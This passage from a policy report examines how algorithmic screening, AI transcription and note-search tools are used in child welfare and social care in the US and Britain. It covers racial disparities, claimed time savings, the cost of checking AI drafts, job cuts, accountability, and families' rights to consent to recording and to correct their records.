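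Earlier research gave more of the credit to the screeners. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the tool's first two years. They calculated that if the county had followed the scores alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole referral and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account.

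Automatic screening was never the county's policy, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison purely theoretical. The comparison is still useful because some critics fear that a county short of money might rely on the scores alone. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since Cheng and colleagues also found that the racial gap was somewhat smaller when screeners had the tool than before it was introduced. Both studies therefore favour screeners with the tool over screeners without it, but they compare screeners with the tool against different alternatives.

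An earlier evaluation for the county, published in 2019, had less clear results. Cheng and colleagues summarise it as finding a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that the evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes across racial groups. The evaluation followed the tool for only 17 months, which is a short time for detecting effects of this size.

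A randomised experiment also provides some support. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers in Colorado who received a risk score for some referrals and not for others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the score reduced racial gaps in contact with the agency, especially for low-risk children. However, only about 4 per cent of the children were Black, and the experiment is part of a research programme led by the same two designers of the Allegheny tool.

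All this evidence concerns scores that come from structured records, and none of it shows that software that reads case notes would narrow a gap. There is reason to doubt that it would, because much of the Allegheny tool's effect came from a default that applied to every family above a certain score. A search tool has no such default. It gives workers more information and lets them decide which families to search for and what to do with the results. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that algorithms without a default recommendation may affect racial gaps differently.

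An agency that buys a name-finder could use their method, though. For a year or two before the launch, it could record how often Black and white children go to relatives when they leave home, then see whether the difference shrinks or grows afterward.

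## Do the tools relieve overburdened staff?

Most agencies that buy this software hope to save staff time, and staff have little of it to spare. American caseworkers average 4.3 hours a day on paperwork and documentation, according to the federal survey that vendors like to quote. In Britain, social workers spend only about 20 per cent of the week face to face with the people they support, as Parker (2026) reports in *Scribe and prejudice?*

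Dumfries and Galloway, a large rural council area in Scotland, studied how its children and families staff spent their time. The staff worked nine unpaid hours a week, travelled for more than a day a week, and spent about a third of their time on administration. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work there, gave these figures in CELCIS's 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said that paperwork is one of the main reasons graduates avoid the profession or leave it. This also affects families, because each departure leaves them with a new worker who knows them only from the file.

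Morgan first considered hiring administrators to take over some of the work, but he had no budget for them and did not want to cut frontline posts to pay for them. He tried Magic Notes instead, the transcription tool now called Beam Notes. Many councils made the same choice. Parker, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Morgan thought that at least 25 of Scotland's 32 councils were using some kind of AI transcription. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* reports that Keir Starmer, as prime minister, claimed AI tools could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork.

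### What social workers say about the tools

*Scribe and Prejudice*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in February 2026, is the fullest account of how these tools work in practice. The institute's researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and technical experts. The results probably underrepresent people who refused to use a tool or gave up on it.

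Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. "I'm not turning my laptop on at the weekend," one said in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Another said they could not imagine doing the job without the tool.

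Many also said they paid better attention in meetings because they no longer had to look down at a laptop. A social worker in Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* called this "liberating". The council chose her for its publicity, but her account is similar to what the interviewees told the researchers. The tools also recorded details that workers might have forgotten.

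Some staff benefit much more than the average. CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on their legal rights to care, summarises the study as finding that the tools can be transformative for neurodivergent or disabled workers. Dyslexia, one form of neurodivergence, makes long written reports especially slow work. The Department of Health and Social Care says the tool used in Swindon particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language is not English. A council could reasonably buy licences for these workers even if a trial found no average saving across its staff.

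The tools are probably most useful in meetings between professionals. Morgan said that staff used to lose 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings to taking notes by hand. The Local Government Association reports that Kingston's council found its tool cut note-taking by about 75 per cent in supervision, the regular meeting in which a manager and a social worker review cases. Both people can correct that record, and neither is under investigation. For similar reasons, many of the interviewees preferred to use the tools for meetings with other professionals.

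### How anyone knows that time was saved

The simplest way to measure time saved is to ask staff, but people are poor at estimating how long routine tasks take, and those who like a new tool may overestimate the saving. It is better to use logs, either by having staff record what they do in each part of the day or by taking times from the agency's case system. Case system times leave out work done elsewhere, such as correcting a draft inside the transcription tool. The best method is a controlled comparison, in which similar teams work with and without the tool during the same weeks.

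Almost every public figure rests on one of the weaker methods.

| Claim | Basis given |
| --- | --- |
| Dumfries and Galloway: up to nine hours a week saved | Staff reports and unspecified data from a pilot in one team |
| Swindon: 63 per cent less administrative time | Average times from a pilot, with no method in the government's announcement |
| Kingston: 75 per cent less note-taking in supervision | The council's own analysis |
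| Worcestershire: 20 to 30 per cent of social workers' time | A forecast |
| Fairfax County, Virginia: 51 per cent less time entering narratives | A pilot with 40 staff, with no method in the county's announcement |
| Augintel: five hours a week for each social worker | Apparently one caseworker's estimate |

None of these accounts mentions a comparison group. Augintel's figure is the only one in the table for software that searches notes, so there is even less evidence of time savings from search tools than from transcription.

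The Dumfries figure needs the most care, because "up to" nine hours describes the best results. The council trained 1,100 staff and let them decide whether to use the tool, and about 300 now use it regularly. Even if every regular user saved nine hours and nobody else saved any, the average across all trained staff would be about two and a half hours. Those who chose to keep using the tool are also likely to be the people it helps most.

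Once the tool has been in full use for a year, Morgan plans to repeat the original study of how staff spend their time. This is a much better test than asking staff how much time they saved, because it covers all their work and has a baseline. It still won't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, such as filling vacancies. Introducing the tool to teams in random order could do that.

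According to the government's figures for Swindon, the average time to write up an assessment under the Care Act, the law on support for adults in England, fell from 4 hours to 1.5. This 62.5 per cent drop matches the headline figure. But the assessment conversation itself also got shorter, falling from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The department presents this as a saving too, while saying in the same announcement that the tool lets social workers spend more time caring for people.

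The meetings may have been shorter partly because workers no longer stop to type. Morgan estimates that typing takes up 30 to 40 per cent of the conversation in some complex meetings. Removing that much from a 90-minute meeting would leave 54 to 63 minutes, so roughly another half an hour is unexplained. The pilot may have included simpler cases, or workers may have moved some questions to a phone call. Otherwise, each person had less time to explain what help they needed. The council should find out which of these happened before it counts the hour as a gain.

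In a larger example, the probation service in England and Wales could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year with its transcription tool, Justice Transcribe, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*, which reports on a case study by the public spending watchdog. The justice ministry and the prison and probation service developed the tool themselves, tested it in 2025 and gave it to all probation officers in early 2026. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* says the saved time is meant for public protection and rehabilitation. The 450,000 hours are an estimate of potential savings, so they don't show how much of that time officers now spend on either.

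### What checking costs

Any time saved depends on how carefully the worker checks the draft. One social worker in the Ada Lovelace study found that the tool had reported suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. She removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained wrong names, "gibberish" or details of the weather. A colleague had left a passage about somebody's cat on one child's file. Another social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

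Some fabrications come from how the software handles bad sound. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reports the argument of Ellen Lefley of JUSTICE, a legal charity, that some tools use a language model to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences. This makes the text easier to read but more likely to contain fabrications. Bruff said that recordings are worse in hospitals and in large families where people shout over each other. So the tools are probably least reliable on some of the visits that are hardest to write up from memory.

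Some interviewees checked their drafts line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. None thought they were missing errors in their own work, but several had seen errors in colleagues' work. They can't all be right about their own work, and a council that relies on staff to report their own mistakes will probably hear of very few.

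How much time the tool saves depends on how thoroughly the worker checks its draft. In an invented example, a social worker takes 45 minutes to write up an hour-long visit by hand. With the tool, she spends 10 minutes adding what the recording missed, such as the mattress on the floor, and then checks the draft. An hour of talk is about 9,000 words, which takes 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If she reads the whole transcript to check the draft, she spends about 46 minutes in total and saves no time.

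| How she checks | Minutes per visit | Time saved per visit | Time saved per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skims the draft | 2 | 33 minutes | 4 hours 24 minutes |
| Reads the draft closely and compares it with her memory | 10 | 25 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Compares the draft with the full transcript | 36 | None (loses 1 minute) | None (loses 8 minutes) |

Close reading seems best for most visits. She was in the room, so she will recognise an invented remark about suicide. Without checking the transcript, she is less likely to notice that the draft left out something the grandmother said. The full comparison is worth the time when a note may go to court. In this example, close reading frees 10 minutes a week for each of her 20 families.

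The figures also show why measuring only the hours saved is a mistake: a council that does so will rate its least careful checkers as its most productive staff. Suppose 300 workers each write eight notes a week with the tool, one draft in 100 contains a serious fabrication, and skimming catches half of these. Twelve fabrications would enter the files every week. Nobody knows the real rate because, as Bruff explained, councils mostly evaluate the tools separately and look for efficiency savings.

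Handwritten notes also contain errors. Parker accepts that a responsible worker using a transcription tool may produce records as good as, or better than, those an overstretched worker writes unaided. Morgan's notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time, and he thinks adults who ask to see their childhood files will now find a fuller account. An evaluator could test whether the tool improves records by asking staff to write up the same recorded meetings with and without it, then counting the errors and omissions in each set.

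Fuller notes take longer to read, which a study of writing time will not measure. If a transcription tool doubled the length of the average note, an average file in the American county that Field and colleagues studied would take about two hours to read instead of one. The extra reading by a supervisor, a lawyer or the next worker would offset some of the time saved in writing. The agency would also have more reason to buy software that summarises the files.

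Benefits agencies face the same trade-off between speed and review. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada planned to use a Google system to draft decisions on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, with an official reviewing each draft. Reading the whole transcript would take up much of the time that the software saves, but an official who reads only the draft can judge whether it makes sense, not whether it leaves out the claimant's best evidence. Unlike a social worker who made a visit, an official who did not conduct the hearing has no memory of it to check the draft against.

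Community Care reports that in Beam's own research, too, practitioners sometimes found it time-consuming to correct the drafts. Councils can reduce this work. Dumfries and Galloway gave Beam 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes so that the drafts would follow its own practice. Morgan has also found that the choice of template matters, because the formal supervision template leaves out talk of the weather and football that the general meeting template includes.

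Even so, he said that staff using the tool may sometimes spend as long on a note as they would without it, and that he accepts this. He also said he would refuse to use a version that put notes straight into the council's case system. Some other authorities are considering this, which would save a minute of copying but remove the only step at which every worker has to handle the text.

### Where the time goes

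Any time the tools save can be spent with families or on more cases, used to cut the council's costs, or given back to the worker. Bruff said councils often hoped for several of these at once, without deciding which should come first.

Workers have the strongest claim to the first few hours a tool saves. Staff in Dumfries and Galloway were working nine hours a week unpaid, so a tool that saved each of them nine hours a week would only bring them back to their contracted hours, and families would see no more of them. Staff would still benefit, and so would families if fewer social workers left. But a council cannot treat these hours as spare capacity, because it never paid for them.

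The Ada Lovelace researchers spoke to staff at one authority that bought a tool to improve work-life balance. The staff were enthusiastic about logging off at 5 pm but said little about doing deeper work with families. At another authority, which wanted to clear its backlog, social workers got through many more cases but still worked very long hours, and they were disappointed that their contact with people had not improved.

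Managers can also raise their expectations. One wanted to test whether social workers could move from one home visit a day to two. Some junior managers set weekly targets for how many people each worker should see now that they had the tool. One interviewee was seeing four times as many people a month. For people who have waited months for an assessment, this may be the most valuable use of the time saved. But it does little for the worker, who has more drafts to check and less time to check each one.

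When interviewed, most social workers felt that they were getting the benefit and could decide how to use it. Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for checking instead of treating it all as an efficiency gain. A council could do this by counting time spent reviewing a draft as part of the visit when it sets caseloads.

Evidence that contact with families rose is weak. One worker used the time she saved to message children on WhatsApp and ask about their day at school, beyond the contact required by law. Others told the researchers that they spent more time with people and built better relationships. These accounts are believable, but they don't include measurements of contact time before and after. Swindon did publish a before-and-after comparison for one type of conversation, and the time it took fell by an hour.

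Morgan insists that his council did not buy the tool to cut costs and has not used it to give social workers more cases. Kingston set the tool's price against the supervision time it saved and put the resulting saving towards prevention services. If those services keep people out of crisis, families may benefit even though their social worker has no more time for them.

The licence is probably not the largest cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs £600 a year for each worker and that an hour of a worker's time costs the council £30. The tool would then cover its price by saving each worker 20 hours a year, or less than half an hour a week. A full account would add training and the extra checks that Morgan asks first-line managers to carry out. But with a threshold this low, a tool can easily look like good value, and a finance director may then ask to see the saving in the accounts.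 Managers in the Ada Lovelace study spoke of pressure to show a return on investment.

### Worcestershire's 22 posts

A council under financial pressure may use saved hours to justify cutting posts. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reported on 17 November that the county council was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent roles in children's and adult social care. Under the proposal, AI would take over the administrative workload, and social workers would use Beam Notes, which might free 20 to 30 per cent of their time.

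At that rate, between 73 and 110 full-time users would free as many hours as 22 posts provide. If each user saved 3 hours 20 minutes a week, like the close reader above, it would take about 240 users. The council would also have to use all of those hours to cover the lost posts, leaving none to spend with families or to reduce unpaid overtime.

A hundred social workers who each have a few spare hours a week, in scattered pieces of 25 minutes, can't easily replace a full-time administrator who can answer the phone when a parent rings in distress. The trade union Unison called the roles "critical to safeguarding" and said it was deeply concerned about automation replacing people. Adam Kent, the council's deputy leader, replied that AI was "a way of transforming services", not of removing staff, and would improve productivity and accuracy.

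Worcestershire council faces a £98 million budget gap next year and plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs. If each of the 22 posts costs £50,000, removing them would save £1.1 million, or about 1 per cent of the gap. The council might have cut these posts even without the software. In that case, the tool may leave the remaining staff better off than they would be without it, though worse off than they are now.

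The proposal was still out for consultation, so it cannot show how such a cut affects a service, but it does show that the fear of job losses is reasonable. The case for removing posts already relies partly on a forecast of saved time, which the council has not yet measured among its own staff. It would be safer to introduce the tool, measure the hours saved over a year and only then decide which posts the council can do without.

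### Who answers for an error

Social workers are responsible for what they put on file, even when a tool drafted it. Newcastle City Council makes practitioners responsible for reviewing and correcting each note, according to its public record of how it uses Magic Notes. Morgan applies the same rule in Dumfries and Galloway. Most interviewees in the Ada Lovelace study accepted this responsibility as part of their professional ethics. But the researchers warned that workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for mistakes that began in the software.

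The rule makes sense for a false statement about a visit, since the worker, unlike the vendor, was there, but it makes less sense for faults that no single worker can see. Parker's example is low-level but persistent gender bias in summaries, which is harder to spot than an invented fact. A social worker who reads one summary at a time cannot make the paired comparisons that revealed this bias in Rickman's study, so the council and the vendor should be responsible for testing for it.

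A council also decides how much time its staff have to check the tools' output. If it doubles the number of visits, it shares responsibility for what a tired worker misses. Bruff said it was unclear who would be accountable if an AI error led to a wrong decision about someone's care, and asked whether responsibility might extend to the companies that make the underlying models. *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, a study of education and practice in England, found that social workers and employers were concerned about who owns AI outputs and who is accountable for them. It also found that many were unsure how they could use AI because there was no national framework.

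Rules on when to use the tools still vary. CASCAIDr reports that some authorities in the study banned transcription for statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about a person's mental capacity, while others allowed it if the worker reviewed the draft and the person consented. Dumfries and Galloway chose to run its pilot in the team that protects adults at risk of harm, partly because the team's work is statutory. Some police forces forbid AI recording in joint meetings, so a social worker may have to follow different rules in two child protection meetings in the same week.

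Official bodies have begun to respond. In September 2026, the PSA's *Joint Statement of Intent*, supported by ten regulators and 28 accredited registers, set out plans for shared principles on how health and care professionals use AI. When the government published its guidance for England in November, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting the use of AI. The guidance is non-statutory, so a worker facing a disciplinary hearing could cite it but not rely on it as a legal defence.

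A recording would often settle who made the mistake, but Lefley says that some tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. If a parent then denies having talked about suicide, the court has only the note and two conflicting memories. She also warns that people may falsely challenge accurate notes because they know that no recording survives. A worker who wrote an honest note is then as exposed as the parent.

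Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect vendors to change the design of these tools, but councils already have some control over how long data is kept. Dumfries and Galloway sets a maximum of 90 days and can ask for earlier deletion, while Newcastle allows Beam to keep data for up to 120 days, according to its record. Even 120 days, or about 17 weeks, may be too short, because courts in England and Wales are supposed to finish care cases within 26 weeks. But keeping every recording for longer would mean storing many hours of intimate conversation about families who never go to court. A council could instead extend storage only for cases where it starts considering court proceedings, provided it does so before the audio is deleted.

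## Do the people described in the notes benefit?

Councils mostly judge transcription tools by the staff time they save, and CASCAIDr reports that there is almost no systematic evidence on how the tools affect people's experience of their care or their records. There is even less evidence on search tools.

The search for expectant mothers in Illinois foster care is the most concrete example any vendor has given of families benefiting. Elisco told Congress that the software found 621 women the state had not known about, who "can now make use of this program". One of these women benefits only if the software identified her correctly, someone offers her help, she is free to refuse it, and the help is useful. Neither Augintel nor the state's child welfare department, DCFS, appears to have published figures on any of these conditions.

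### From a flag to a home visit

The count of 621 women looks high. *Children of Young Parents in Care at Higher Risk*, from Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago, followed 2,487 children born to young people in Illinois foster care between 2000 and 2008, or about 276 a year. At that rate, roughly 200 expectant parents would be in care at any one time. The 621 women, plus those the department already knew about, come to more than three times that number. Pregnancies that did not end in a birth and any children the study missed are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The software may have counted several years of pregnancies or included women outside foster care.

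The department could check the flags against birth records. *Caseworker documentation of mothers in foster care* used California birth records to measure what proportion of young mothers the agency's own records had identified correctly. The same match in Illinois would reveal many of the wrong flags, as well as the mothers the software missed.

The software can find a pregnancy only if someone has written about it, so at least one person at the agency probably knew. Illinois DCFS's *Procedures 331* (2019) already listed the identification of a pregnant youth in care among the "significant events" that staff had to report in the state's case system. Elisco blamed outdated systems for the missing mothers, but the old system had a place to report a pregnancy. Either staff often didn't use it or nobody added up the reports. If the agency had reminded caseworkers to report pregnancies, it might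 have found some of the same women. The flag is more useful to a woman whose caseworker has left or has never heard of the programme. On its *Teen Parenting* page, Illinois DCFS asks pregnant youth to contact their caseworker themselves, but a teenager who doesn't trust her caseworker may not.

According to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Supports and Services for Expectant and Parenting Youth in Foster Care* (2025), state policy entitles her to unbiased counselling on parenting, adoption, transfer of guardianship and abortion, including the legal deadlines for each. A flag late in the pregnancy may come after some of those deadlines. A worker who begins by offering a programme for mothers may also seem to assume that she has already decided.

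A young woman in foster care may well refuse help, and she has a particular reason to be careful, because the agency offering it can also take her baby. *Social contexts and black families engagement in early childhood programs* (2025) notes that many families refuse home visits, or agree to them and are then never available. Earlier research linked such decisions to unstable housing and fear of judgment, among other reasons, and this study examines whether surveillance by child welfare agencies also discourages Black families.

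Illinois has tested home visits for young parents in foster care. By an early count from Brightpoint, the pilot had received 35 referrals and was serving 17 young parents. Some of the other 18 may have declined, moved or still been waiting. The visits were voluntary, according to CWLA's *Partnering to Serve Pregnant and Parenting Youth in Foster Care*. But all young parents in the state's care must complete a course on safe sleep and infant care, according to Chapin Hall's *Risk Reduction Training for Youth in Care Improves Parenting Skills*.

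The young women seem to have benefited from the visits. Chapin Hall's *Challenges, Benefits Found in Providing Home Visiting Services* reports that over 29 months, home visitors and doulas (people who support women through pregnancy and birth) made 972 visits to 43 participants, or about 23 each. Participants and staff described improved parenting skills and understanding of child development. One participant said her home visitor "kind of became a mother figure", and another visitor looked after a baby while the mother went to a job interview. These accounts come from people who took part, so they don't show how the young women would have fared without the visits.

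The pilot was also too small to serve all 621 flagged women, which would take about 14 times as many places. For some of them, a foster home that will take both mother and baby may matter more than a visitor. The Illinois General Assembly's *IL HB4671* (2024) would have covered foster families' reasonable costs for pregnant and parenting youth, but it went back to committee in May 2024.

### How the same flag could bring scrutiny

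From a pregnancy flag, the agency also learns that someone already in its care will soon have a baby. Of the children Chapin Hall followed, 39 per cent were the subject of an investigation before their fifth birthday, and 11 per cent went into out-of-home care. If the same rates applied to 621 births, the agency would investigate about 242 of the children and place about 68 away from home. Most of this would presumably happen without the software, since the agency would learn of the baby anyway. With earlier notice, staff have more time to help, but also to gather evidence against the mother.

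Under the 2019 procedures, the worker's superiors and everyone with access to the state's log of significant events can see a reported pregnancy. Where local courts require it, the worker also summarises such events in a report for the hearing on the young person's future. State policy lets a pregnant youth make her own medical decisions, but she has much less control over who at the agency knows she is pregnant.

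After the birth, a worker may carry out a New Birth Assessment, which identifies the parent's and child's needs and any risks. On every home visit, the worker must look at where the baby sleeps and record it in a note. If that note mentions a missing crib, Augintel's "Sleep Safety" flag could pick it up. The agency must make sure the baby has a crib, so the flag may help the mother get one, but the note could also become part of a case against her. If she stops answering the door to her home visitor, the "Family Non-Engagement" flag could make her refusal of voluntary help look like a warning sign.

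There is some evidence that asking for help can lead to an investigation. Just Tech's *Biomedical surveillance in the child welfare system* describes parents who sought help, for example with domestic violence, and unknowingly triggered reports to the state's child abuse hotline. DCFS removed children from some participants in the Illinois pilot, although CWLA doesn't say whether anything a home visitor saw contributed to the removals. Chapin Hall found a higher risk of agency involvement when the parent was still in foster care. Closer monitoring could explain this, but so could the difficulties that kept the parent in care.

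Georgetown Law's *Data and Automation in Child Welfare* objects to mining people's "most basic human needs" for data used to target families for intervention. An agency that still wants to use the pregnancy flag could show it only to staff who arrange support, keep it out of risk assessments, and forbid staff to record a refusal as non-engagement. Declining a home visit would then no longer count against the mother, though staff who saw a child in danger would still have to act. Illinois already has a similar rule for drug and alcohol treatment records, which DCFS's *Procedures 302 Appendices* allows staff to disclose only with consent.

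### Relatives found in notes

Elisco's claim that the software triples a child's network of relatives and family friends has the same gap. He gave the subcommittee no figure for how many children went to live with someone on the longer list, or even heard from one of them. A new name helps a child only if somebody calls that person, the person is safe and willing, and the child wants the contact. Regular contact with one relative may matter more to the child than a longer list.

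The search can also put a family's privacy and safety at risk. A call to a great-uncle tells him that the child is in care, which the mother may have kept from him. If she has fled a violent partner, the relative may be the partner's brother. An agency should ask the parent and, where possible, the child before it starts calling. To measure the benefit, it could count how many children live with relatives and how many are still there a year later.

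### What parents and workers asked for

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues held seven online workshops with 35 people for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022). Fourteen participants described themselves as parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked for an agency or trained in child social work, with some overlap. The researchers explained how predictive risk models work, then asked participants what an ideal system for protecting children would look like and invited them to propose changes, with or without technology.

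Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes and five agreed. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Several participants wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies instead of families. One, who ran a private agency and had grown up in foster care, argued that six past cases meant six times when the agency had failed to help. Others suggested giving money directly to families, or building a tool that would tell people such as teachers when to call a support service instead of the hotline.

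Participants disagreed about using predictions to offer help, which is close to what Illinois does with the pregnancy flag. Some liked the idea of software that directed childcare or housing to families who needed it. Others thought this would bring more families under surveillance. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency had investigated her and removed her child.

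The researchers recruited through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, so the group probably included more critics than a random sample would. Few participants had grown up in foster care, and nobody asked them about searching notes. Still, caseworkers often agreed with parents, more than the researchers had expected.

An earlier and larger study, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), reached a milder conclusion. The researchers held workshops with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. They found that general distrust of the system contributed significantly to discomfort with algorithms, and they recommended greater transparency and better communication. The team included the two researchers who built Allegheny County's screening tool. Stapleton and colleagues point out that these workshops,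 held in partnership with an agency, covered specific design choices and not whether to use the tools at all. If parents distrust the agency because of how it has treated them, clearer communication about its software is unlikely to change their minds.

One exercise from the earlier workshops is especially relevant to the Illinois search. According to slides by Chouldechova (2020), participants in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* approved of offering young mothers home visits. But they thought it sounded like a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and they were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool.

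This gives agencies a reason to keep quiet about the software. But a woman who doesn't know how the agency found her can't easily correct a mistaken flag or ask who else has seen it. A caseworker could tell her that a search of old notes suggested she was pregnant, then ask whether that was right and whether she would like help. That is honest about the search and doesn't involve a prediction.

### How carers judge recorded assessments

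British researchers have tested reactions to transcription tools more directly. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed the answers of 1,102. Each read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful while a social worker assesses their needs at home. Participants read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the social worker typed notes, used an AI summary and checked it, or used an AI summary without checking it. They then rated how fair the process was on a scale with a midpoint of 3.

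| Statement | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Respected Alex's privacy and confidentiality | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |

Checking made a large difference, but concerns remained about privacy and about treating Alex as a case. In the checked version, the social worker makes sure that the summary reflects the conversation. Some social workers skim their drafts for two minutes, so real practice often falls between the last two columns. A council therefore can't assume that people would rate skimmed summaries as highly as carefully checked ones.

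The scenario also didn't say whether anyone had asked Alex's permission to record, which may have lowered the privacy scores. About half the participants cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment, so they knew more about the process than most people. Still, they were judging an invented meeting with an adult who wanted help, and a parent under investigation has much more to lose from a bad summary.

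Participants also wrote nearly 46,000 words of comments. Many would accept the tools if the person described in the notes consented, and some wanted that person to receive a copy of the summary and a chance to correct it. Others thought software would miss tone and emotion. At the CELCIS webinar, Meers said the strongest opponents were mostly older participants. Councils could ask local people such questions before they buy, as Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* did in a pilot on Magic Notes.

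### Not having to tell it again

Good retrieval could spare people a lot of pain. A teenager with a sixth caseworker should not have to describe the same assault a sixth time. Elisco says his company hears many stories of families "finally feeling heard by the system". He offers no survey of young people, but the benefit is plausible and could matter more to them than any saving in staff time.

The old account may be wrong, though, or the teenager may not want this worker to know about it. The worker could read the notes first, briefly tell her what they contain and ask whether she wants to correct or add anything, so that she doesn't have to start from the beginning.

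Transcription can also preserve what people said. Stephen Morgan of Dumfries and Galloway told the webinar that he can ask the tool for a participant's exact words, which few people could write down by hand. A file could then keep a child's own explanation alongside the social worker's summary.

Participants in Stapleton's workshops wanted tools to focus more on strengths, including what parents were already doing to keep a child safe. Augintel's software searches for strengths, according to Elisco, so a worker preparing for court could use it to look for visits a father kept or a grandmother who cooks the meals. An agency could check whether its staff use the software this way by counting how often they open the strengths in a case and how often they open the risks.

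### When an entry is wrong

The invented note about seven-month-old Kayla leaves unclear whether the mother or the grandmother takes pills for her back. Suppose the grandmother takes them, but the software lists them under the mother's name. To get the entry corrected, the mother has to learn that it exists, see it and persuade someone to change it.

In Britain, whether staff ask for consent to record can depend on the setting. On home visits in Dumfries and Galloway, staff explain the tool, and people can refuse it or have it turned off partway through. Morgan said that the people who refused were parents or carers, and that children may be more likely to go along because of the imbalance of power. At office meetings, such as those to plan a child's care, staff tell people about the recording but do not ask for consent, because the council relies on its legal power to carry out public tasks.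 Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that consent is hard to discuss in a crisis. Some children are uncomfortable with recording because of earlier police interviews.

Refusing to be recorded may not keep the conversation out of the software. Bruff found that some social workers dictated their notes into the tool in the car after a person had declined. Someone who objects to AI, and not just to the recording, would have to say so. Illinois law forbids secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, but it does not protect against a search of existing notes.

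People in Britain have a broader right to see their records. Data protection law entitles them to a copy of the personal information a council holds about them, normally within a month. The council can withhold social work records if disclosure is likely to cause serious harm, and can remove information about other people. In Illinois, the subject of an abuse report can get a copy of what the state's central register holds on the case, except details that would identify whoever made the report. The register isn't the whole case file, so a parent may need a lawyer to get years of caseworkers' notes.

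A person in Britain can also ask the council to correct inaccurate facts and can complain to the Information Commissioner if it refuses. Opinions are harder to change, because the council can usually keep "mother seemed guarded" if the file makes clear that this was the worker's view, though it can add that the mother disagrees. In Illinois, a person whom the Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS) has found responsible for abuse or neglect has 60 days to ask it to amend or remove the record. One of the DCFS *Policy Guides* covers these appeals. The appeal is about the finding, so it is a poor way to correct a single sentence in a note, and many investigations end without a finding to appeal.

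None of these rights helps Kayla's mother much if she sees only the note. The sentence "She takes pills for her back" is true of the grandmother, so the note contains nothing to correct. The mistake is in the software's list. In Britain, her right of access should in principle cover a label stored under her name, because it is information about her. But she would have to know to ask for it, and if nobody saved the results of a search, there may be nothing to disclose. In Illinois, it is unclear whether a parent can obtain the flags or a record of the searches. Elisco testified about alerts to staff but did not mention telling families.

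Residents can learn from Newcastle's public record that the council uses a transcription tool, but not what the tool wrote about them. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants more councils to publish such records and, according to CASCAIDr, wants AI-generated notes to be clearly identifiable. An agency buying a search tool could also use the contract to require that, when a person asks for their file, the supplier also produce every flag and saved summary about them and a log of the searches. If the agency corrects a note, the supplier should have to update everything the software derived from it.

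A parent can also challenge an entry in court. Illinois law gives parents in child protection cases the right to have a lawyer, examine relevant records and question witnesses. Parents in British care proceedings can have a lawyer question the social worker. But a worker may remember little about a visit from three years ago, and a lawyer who doesn't know that software drafted the note won't think to ask how carefully the worker checked it. Bruff asked how much weight courts should give software-drafted records compared with ones written by people, and neither country has a settled answer.

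Some of Stapleton's participants wanted data to help parents' advocates test agencies' claims. An agency with a search tool could do this at little cost by letting the parent's lawyer choose some of the searches. In Kayla's case, the lawyer might start with "quit drinking", "works nights" and "visit cancelled".
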